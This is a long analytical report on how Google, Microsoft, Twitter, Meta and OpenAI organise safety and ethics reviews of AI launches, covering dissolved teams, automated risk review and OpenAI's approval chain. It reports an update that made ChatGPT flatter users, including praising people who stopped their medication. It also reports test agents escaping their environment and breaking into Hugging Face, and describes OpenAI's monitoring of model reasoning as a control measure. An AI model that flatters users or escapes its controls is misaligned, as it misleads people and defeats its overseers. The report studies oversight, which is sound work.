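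A director can correct a report without silencing the reviewers by attaching her own opinion and sending both documents to the executives. They would then see the disagreement and could question the reviewers directly. Reading both documents would take only a few more minutes, which is very little time when a company is about to release a product to the public. The same problem can arise wherever one person speaks for all the safety staff, as at OpenAI, which later put its safety staff under a single head.

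Incentives make the problem worse. The former employee told Fox Business that promotion at Google depended on launching products and making them succeed. A director who regularly forwards recommendations to stop a launch will be unpopular with colleagues whose support she needs for her other work. This would put pressure on anyone in Gennai's position, but nothing in the public accounts shows that it motivated her.

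### The end of the Responsible Innovation team

Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide compliance office in 2022 and described the move as a sign of maturity. The number of reviews more than doubled in 2023, to over 500, and most of them concerned plans to put generative AI into products. To handle the increase, Google made the reviews part of its general system for managing business risk, and began using a company-wide process to check early designs against existing laws, likely future laws and the AI Principles.

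Making ethics review part of a larger system can make it harder for a product team to avoid, but it can also change what reviewers look for. The former employee said the main question had shifted from how a model might affect users to what risk it posed to Google. Harm to users is also a risk to Google when it would lead to a lawsuit or a scandal, but much of it would not.

In January 2024, Gennai, the team's founder, left her role and Google moved 90 per cent of the team to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The reviewers lost their separate team but stayed under the same senior executive, because trust and safety, like the compliance office, belonged to Walker's global affairs division. Google has not explained which approvals moved with them, so it is unclear whether they lost any power over launches.

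A few weeks later, Google suspended the Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that was clearly wrong. Google had dropped its earlier caution about photorealistic people. In 2023 its reviewers had weighed the danger of faked photographs against the benefits to small businesses and agreed to release such tools with strict testing and filters. Much of the work on the Gemini feature must have taken place before the break-up in January, so the break-up is unlikely to be the only cause of the failure.

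### Who reviews Google's launches in 2026

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves models, and separate reviews cover applications. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Google, the council makes recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of very capable AI. It does not approve individual launches.

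Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets further rules for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reaches one of the defined risk levels, Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. At the higher levels, staff must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. As written, the framework gives the governance function a sign-off over these releases, which the Bard reviewers did not have.

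The framework does not identify who gives this approval. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but does not specify whether a reviewer's objection must reach the final decision-maker in the reviewer's own words. A critical analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and objected that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

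Two other provisions would have helped Bard's supporters. Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small group of trusted testers, if the same unnamed function agrees. That is a clearer rule for experiments than Google seems to have had in 2023, and a public waiting list would be hard to justify under it. Google may also consider what rival models can already do. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, another release adds less risk. This argument is sound for any single launch, but if every developer uses it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

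In February 2025, Google also changed the principles its reviewers apply, removing the list of AI it would not build. The list included the promises on weapons and surveillance that followed the Maven protest. A reviewer can still argue that a military project's harms outweigh its benefits, but can no longer point to a rule against it.

Outsiders rely on Google's published safety reports to judge how well the current system works, and these reports have sometimes come late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without the usual model card, although it had promised governments that it would disclose its models' abilities and limits. Google DeepMind said it had tested the model before release. For its latest model, the company published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes sections on independent outside tests of whether the model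 would help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

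## Central ethics teams dissolved at Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

On 6 March 2023, Microsoft laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team. Twitter had dismissed its machine learning ethics team four months earlier, and Meta broke up one ethics team in 2022 and another in 2023. These central teams mainly gave advice or did research. Microsoft and Meta kept many of the staff and argued that the work would go better if it were spread across the company.

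### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft divided its ethics work between two groups. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and Ethics and Society helped designers and engineers apply them to particular products. According to a former member interviewed for Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, colleagues would read the rules and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how, and wrote new rules where there were none. It also used a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people, while they could still change it.

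The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft cut it to about seven in a reorganisation and moved most of the others to different jobs in the company. John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, explained the change to the team in a meeting, according to audio obtained by Platformer. He said there was "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". Microsoft's chief technology officer also helps to lead its Responsible AI Council, so the same executive has to push for both speed and caution.

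One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, because the team had always worried about the harm Microsoft did to society. "I don't think I will," he answered, explaining that the pressures had not changed. He promised that the team would continue, but said it was "evolving" and that more of the work would happen inside the product teams.

The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. Five months later, Montgomery called them to an online meeting for a "business critical update" and they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The company was then cutting 10,000 jobs, just under 5 per cent of its workforce. Fortune (2023) pointed out that layoffs were fashionable across the big technology companies, which makes any single cut harder to interpret. But general cost-cutting does not explain why Microsoft moved most of the team's members in October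 without dismissing them.

Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. That may well be true, but the former members had spent their days turning general principles into design decisions, and they doubted that anyone else would. The timing troubled Duri Long, an assistant professor quoted in Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, because Microsoft was then building ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing, and other services.

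Montgomery's remarks are better evidence of the company's motives than its public statement, because he was speaking privately to the people affected. In the passages Platformer published, he attributed the move into product teams to pressure to ship, and did not claim that the new arrangement would catch more faults. A lot of money was at stake, as Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

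### The memo on Bing Image Creator

In 2022, Ethics and Society wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that used OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. The team had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". It warned that artists could lose income and that their complaints would damage Microsoft's brand. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made, so someone could claim to own a near-copy of another person's work.

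The team proposed remedies that included blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for it. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in a handful of countries that October without doing either. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo. Both accounts can be true, since the company could have made smaller changes without adopting either remedy.

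The memo focused on bad publicity, although the reviewers who wrote it were clearly also worried about artists' livelihoods. Reviewers who can only advise have good reason to write this way, because a product manager has to care about the brand. But this argument gives a manager who expects to survive the complaints little reason to act.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with procedures set up in 2021. In a 2023 statement, Microsoft said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds for the most advanced models. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in a further product. The reviewers investigated what the model could do, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience releasing earlier systems. They reviewed several models,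 including GPT-4.

On paper, this review was a stronger check than the Ethics and Society team, because it was required and half the people responsible for it worked for a company that Microsoft did not control.

In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India who did not know about the new model, against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the New Yorker investigation behind this account, for which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Windows Central adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, knew of the test and failed to share the information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

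If the report is right, the board's sign-off depended on Microsoft asking for it. Microsoft already had the model and the search engine, so it could connect them without the board's approval. A stronger arrangement would have kept the model out of Bing until the board approved its use, just as a bank holds a large payment until a second person enters a code.

The word "test" may also have made the step easier to skip. Jen Gennai of Google defended the release of Bard a few months later by calling it an experiment. In both cases the company was testing an unfinished model on the public, and the users in India had not even joined a waiting list.

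OpenAI warned Microsoft again before the new Bing came out, this time about the risks of building a search chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched it anyway. The chatbot became disturbingly personal with some users, and the company had to shorten conversations for a while (Fortune, 2024). In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer wrote to the board and to lawmakers, which suggests that the engineer no longer expected an answer from managers.

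Microsoft's reviewers had more success with another company's model. In July 2025 Microsoft was preparing to offer its cloud customers Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Days before Musk introduced the model, the Grok chatbot had posted praise of Hitler on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* reports that Microsoft's testers spent July attacking the model, that one source called the early results "very ugly", and that the company held back from offering it to all customers. The reviewers could evidently slow a launch in 2025, but this was easier because the scandal was already public and Microsoft had plenty of other models to sell.

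### Twitter's machine learning ethics team

Rumman Chowdhury ran Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. According to TechPoint, the team began in research and worked alongside the product teams from about 2020.

Twitter's ethics team was unusual in publishing results that embarrassed its employer. In 2021 it studied the software that cropped photographs to fit the timeline, after users complained that the software cut out Black people's faces. The team found that it favoured white people over Black people and women over men, by a few percentage points in each case. The team concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, and Twitter largely stopped cropping them automatically. The team then released the cropping code and held what Gizmodo calls the first algorithmic bias bounty, a contest that paid outsiders to find further harms. Later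 that year, Twitter researchers reported that the ranked timeline boosted politicians on the right more than those on the left in six of the seven countries they studied, but they could not explain why.

Google had pressed its researchers to soften such findings, but Twitter's executives let their staff publish, which gave the team influence that did not depend on signing off on releases. Once the team had published its finding that the cropping software was biased, the company had to fix the software or explain why it would not. But the executives could withdraw permission to publish at any time, and new executives took over in October 2022.

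Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October. A week later Chowdhury was locked out of her work email and posted a screenshot with the message "Happy layoff eve!" Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen of her colleagues who had also lost their jobs. Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022) noted in *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker* that Twitter dismissed the team shortly before laying off half its staff. Twitter also cut its human rights team the same week. Amnesty International USA (2022) protested that Twitter had already failed to deal with abuse on the platform, much of it aimed at women from marginalised communities.

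An ethics reviewer at Twitter was therefore more likely to lose her job than the average employee. Musk wanted to halve the staff quickly and probably started with people the site could run without. The dismissals were probably not retaliation for a particular objection, since he had owned the company for only a few days and nobody has described a dispute over a launch. Chowdhury suspected prejudice as well. In a comment published by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, she said many people took the work of ethics teams for "some like, woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. Her team's best-known political finding was that the algorithm favoured the right, which a new owner could easily have read as a partisan complaint.

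### Meta's two dissolved teams

Facebook, as Meta was then called, built up its Responsible Innovation team in the years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British consultancy allegedly misused the data of millions of Facebook users to influence the 2016 US election. The team had about two dozen members, including engineers, ethicists and people with experience in civil rights. They advised product teams on what the vice-president who oversaw them called "potential harms across a broad spectrum of societal issues" (Engadget, *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*). PC Gamer reported that they advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter possible partners by race.

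Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, and the news came out that September. A spokesperson said the company still shared the team's goals but preferred teams for specific issues to one team for all of them, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. APH Networks reported in *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* that most members would do similar work elsewhere in Meta, although the company did not guarantee them jobs.

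Zvika Krieger, who had led the team until earlier that year, blamed the economy. He told Vanham and colleagues that when a company cuts spending, such teams face "a higher bar" for showing their impact. He added that Meta still employed thousands of people on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because nobody wants to use a platform full of toxic speech. Hemant Taneja, a venture capitalist who promotes responsible innovation, saw a more basic problem, which was that Meta had created the team in reaction to a scandal without changing a business model that forced the company to choose between profit and its effect on society.

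Krieger's explanation fits the kind of work the team did. Meta can count the abusive posts a moderator removes, but it has no similar count for an adviser who persuades a dating app's developers to drop a race filter. Within a year or two, few people remember that anyone wanted the filter.

Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team in November 2023, after laying off some of its members earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Verdict reported that most of the remaining members joined the generative AI group, which Meta had formed in February to develop products, and that the rest moved to AI infrastructure. The generative AI group was building Meta's chatbots, but Meta said the reassigned staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

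### The chatbot rules that Meta's chief ethicist approved

Meta released chatbots designed for companionship in early 2024. In August 2025, Reuters revealed Meta's rules for what its chatbots could say, a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules, as reproduced in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make up a story that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, as long as it added that the story was untrue.

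According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved these rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

In this case the reviewers' approval was required, and they gave it. Such a requirement protects users only if the reviewers read the document and are prepared to refuse. Meta's explanation would mean that several departments overlooked the passages. That is possible in 200 pages, particularly if each department assumed that another had checked the part about children. But the rules also limited how a chatbot could describe children under 13, so somebody had considered what to allow and made the wrong decision.

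Some of Meta's safety staff had objected. Their emails, described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. In March another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach unwise.

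New Mexico accused Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, of rejecting his safety staff's recommendations. Meta replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. He seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis about the underage characters, but the messages support the state on parental controls. A summary of a February 2024 meeting also records that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed".

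None of the cited documents is by Zuckerberg himself. The safety staff learned of his decision from the managers whose product they were trying to restrict, so they could not easily check what he had been told or exactly what he had decided. This matters beyond the lawsuit because it is hard to hold anyone answerable for an override without a record of who decided and why.

Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 while it built a new version. Fortune (2026) reported that in March a jury in Santa Fe found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered the company to pay $375 million. The case covered the safety of Meta's platforms in general, so the verdict cannot be attributed to the chatbots. The trial evidence included internal calculations by Meta employees. Written warnings can therefore affect a court case years later, even if executives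 ignored them at the time. Companies know this, and Platformer observed that it is one reason they are uncomfortable having ethics reviewers around.

### Automated risk review at Meta

The dissolved ethics teams could only advise, but Meta had other reviewers with more power. For years, staff who assessed risks had to approve every new feature before it reached Facebook or Instagram users. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made privacy reviews compulsory.

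Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in May 2025 (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what it had to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had done so. A person would review the project if it raised new kinds of risk or if the product team asked. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

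Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit the results. But the documents showed it was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* reported, citing The Information, that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

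Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called NPR's account a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that people wrote the rules in advance and software applied them. For instance, software might check a new product against fixed rules on deleting data, and anything those rules did not cover would go to a person.

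Sherman's point is fair for a rule about deleting data, because the human judgement is the same whether a reviewer applies it a thousand times or writes it down once. It is weaker for harms that nobody has foreseen, because the software checks only for problems somebody has already thought of. For example, a team adding a feature that shows users which of their friends are nearby could truthfully state on the questionnaire that it collects location data and that users have agreed to this. A reviewer who had once worked with victims of domestic violence might have asked what happens when one of those friends is a former husband.

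The change also means that most launches no longer wait for a reviewer unless something in the answers sends them to one. Krieger told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products and not mainly on privacy. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, argued that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact.

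There is still a real case for automation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the programme, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (2026) that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours collecting information and filling in forms before they could start one. He says AI now also scans product plans and code as engineers write them, so teams learn of problems while they are still easy to fix. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with checks by humans. Krieger himself thought the reviews could be streamlined.

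In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Protti's explanation, reported in Shibu (2025), *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, was that routine work no longer needed as many people. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number of cuts at more than 100. In March 2026, Protti wrote that the goal was to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default". In most cases, he wrote, AI makes a first pass while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and difficult problems. He did not disclose how many launches people had examined or how many they had delayed.

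In 2026 Meta considered cutting some teams elsewhere in the company by up to 60 per cent and giving their work to AI agents, but it cancelled a second round of layoffs when the agents did less than it had hoped, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). In November, employees complained that the AI systems replacing human moderators misunderstood posts, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

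Even if Meta's figures are right, they are not much of a guide to launch reviews. A moderation system handles millions of similar posts, and Meta can check its decisions against those of experienced moderators. A new product may be unlike anything the company has launched before, and its worst effects may take months to appear.

### Reviewers inside product groups or outside them

These cases partly support the argument for putting reviewers in product groups. Microsoft's central team found the fault in Bing Image Creator but, according to its members, could not get its main remedies adopted. Someone who had helped design the tool might have had the names of living artists blocked before a launch date was set. Twitter's team got results while working alongside product teams. A team of seven also cannot look closely at everything Microsoft makes. Holmes reported in The Information that OpenAI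 gave a similar reason in 2024 when it folded a safety team into its wider research division.

Krieger's point about incentives is the main evidence on the other side. He had led a central team, so he had an interest in defending such teams, but he could also see how product managers at Meta earned promotions. A reviewer who joins a product group comes under the same pressure as its managers, even if she hears about products sooner.

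The companies' later actions also weaken their argument. If Microsoft and Meta had moved reviewers mainly to make them more effective, they would have had good reason to give the new posts clear authority over launches and to announce it. Neither did so when it broke up its teams. Meta instead laid off part of its Responsible AI team, moved the rest, and cut the risk staff two years later. It now describes the whole company as its "first line of defence" on privacy, guided by compliance experts (Meta). Expecting this of 70,000 employees is reasonable, but it makes it hard to tell whose job it was to object to a particular launch.

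Meta's chatbots are a difficult case for both sides. Sinha and Davis, who worked on safety policy for the whole company, recognised the danger early. Their independence helped them object but not prevail, because the product's leaders could appeal to the chief executive. The chief ethicist could have withheld approval but gave it. Moving any of these people into or out of the generative AI group would probably have changed little. A rule requiring the launch to wait until the head of child safety agreed, or Zuckerberg overruled her in writing, might have changed more.

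As of 2026, staff in Microsoft's product teams do much of the ethics work, while a central office sets the rules and specialists review sensitive uses. Microsoft lost people who were good at spotting harm early when it closed Ethics and Society, but launches had not needed that team's approval. Meta's automation removed a required approval for most of its launches, yet it drew less protest than the closure of a team of two dozen advisers.

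## OpenAI's chain of approval and the launches that tested it

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the company's most dangerous models, and its safety reviewers advise him. Google does not disclose who makes this decision. OpenAI's rule comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

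### From test results to a decision

The framework tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In hacking, for example, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a goal.

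Testers begin with automated evaluations, which the framework requires before release for every model it covers. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. If the results leave doubt, the testers can have specialists attack the model or run laboratory studies. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and how well that protection works.

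Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, more tests, or stronger protections. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still addressing the risk.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports from management. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

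### Where advice ends and a veto begins

The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". If the group finds a new model's defences against hackers too weak and the chief executive disagrees, he can release it immediately without breaking the rules. OpenAI has promised not to release such a model until its safeguards are sufficient, but he makes the final judgement on whether they are.

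The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who frequently objects may not get another term. The chair makes the group's decisions, so one person can determine what advice leadership receives, as Jen Gennai did in Google's review of Bard.

OpenAI's reviewers have one protection that Bard's lacked. The company records the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with highly sensitive details left out, so a tester can check whether an objection was kept. OpenAI promises to explain its decisions on major releases to the public, but it does not promise to publish what the group recommended.

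The group has more influence over the rating than over the release. It approves the scenarios that define each threshold and decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework applies to a model. Leadership could overrule it here too, but disputing a test result is more awkward for an executive than arguing that the existing safeguards are good enough.

Only the board and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch that the chief executive wants. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave up his seat on it. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who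 chaired the committee, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so.

The committee can veto a launch, but the framework doesn't require its approval before a launch goes ahead. Its members are part-time directors who depend on management for most of their information. To block a launch, they have to learn of a problem, understand it and act before the launch date.

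### What OpenAI changed in 2025

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates the first version to 18 December 2023. That version already created the Safety Advisory Group and a Preparedness team to run the tests, and gave leadership the final say. The larger changes since then were to what the reviewers had to measure.

The 2023 version had four risk levels, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards switched on. In 2025 the company dropped the two lower levels and called the method of repeating the tests on a safeguarded model "flawed". That criticism is fair, because a model that refuses every question about viruses will score low even if one clever prompt makes it answer. Reviewers now assess each safeguard separately, which is better science but leaves more to judgement. A high score no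 longer blocks a launch by itself, and the chief executive decides whether the protections around a High model are "sufficient".

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do, because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. The company handles persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. Another clause, similar to Google's, lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but OpenAI must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

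The board's access to information also changed, though less obviously. Under the 2023 version, directors would receive the relevant documents without having to ask. The current one gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. Directors can still get whatever they ask for, but they have to know about an objection before they can ask about it.

### The board's failed removal of Altman

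The directors' power had already failed once, in a dispute much bigger than a launch. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. A non-profit then controlled OpenAI, and nobody seriously disputed that its board could dismiss him.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that would value the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

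The board had used its strongest formal power and lost, because the company depended on staff and investors who could leave. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman, and that they had not done so over concerns about product safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

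The committee's veto could still work. Delaying a model by a month threatens employees and investors far less than removing the chief executive, and few people would resign over it. The directors of 2023 also kept their reasons to themselves, while a committee could easily explain a delay by citing a failed test. But if Altman and most of the staff were determined to launch, the directors would need outside support or a very clear case to hold out against them.

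### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the Preparedness team had about a week to test it for severe risks, and that OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI had spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4. One employee told the Post that OpenAI had failed at the process. A member of the Preparedness team said the week had been enough to finish the tests, but acknowledged that this was not the best way to do them.

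The Wall Street Journal later gave a harsher account, reporting that safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. The Journal's sources said that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful. In its system card, published in August, three months after the launch, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for everything else. Medium was the highest rating the 2023 rules allowed for a release.

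The published rating and the Journal's report conflict, and outsiders cannot tell which is right. Even by OpenAI's account, the result for persuasion was close to the limit, which is when a second check is worth having. The company stopped tracking that category the following year.

OpenAI's executives set the release date for GPT-4o, and the testers had to fit their work into the days that were left, so the executives did not need to override anyone. Nobody has described a reviewer who objected to the release and was overruled. Requiring a model to pass tests before release gives reviewers little power if someone else decides how long the tests can take.

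### The flattering update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It praised terrible business plans and congratulated users who said they had stopped taking their medication. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an unusually frank account of the decision to release it, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

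OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the company believed the ratings had weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a test against the old version seemed to like it.

Some expert testers who tried the model before release felt that it was slightly off. They mostly worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery, which OpenAI had no test for. The company weighed their vague concerns against good test results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

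The decision-makers had a reasonable excuse, since a company that held back every update because a tester disliked its tone would release very little. But people will probably rate a model highly if it flatters them, so the users' approval reflected the flattery as much as the model's quality, and the numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The testers were the only people in the process whose job was to notice this.

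The Preparedness Framework would not have helped these testers, because it covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, and flattery does not meet that threshold. OpenAI had also stopped tracking persuasion, the closest category, ten days before the update. The testers therefore had even less formal standing than the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendation at least has to reach the chief executive.

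OpenAI promised to change this by formally treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and user tests looked good. It did not say who would have the authority to block a launch.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

In late July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading public model, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part. GPT-6 Astra, the company's next major model, was not involved but was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

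On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although it had not yet given Astra a firm rating, OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the announcement as a slowdown of the release.

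The firm rating came with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave the model the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find a way in. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had an attack that worked on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official release. In a separate test it took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

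Irregular, an outside security company, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited these results to argue for a lower rating, which would have spared it a lot of work. It chose Critical, which suggests that the raters were free to report what they found.

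Under the framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development of the model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had not written such a standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it was still using the 2025 definition of Critical, and it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI may have regarded those controls as the missing standard, in which case the halt could end as soon as it had written them down. The framework's text allows this reading, but it means that the executives who had to stop work also decided what would allow them to restart it.

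OpenAI encrypted copies of the model and set up software that monitors all the model's work with tools, including its written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. The software alerts staff who can stop a task immediately. New versions must also pass a set of behaviour tests before employees can use them widely. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the pause with the stance of Anthropic, which had just insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on.

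OpenAI began a phased release of Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). In the system card's only sentence on the approval, OpenAI says that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. The wording implies that the group supported the release, but OpenAI did not publish the recommendation or any conditions attached to it.

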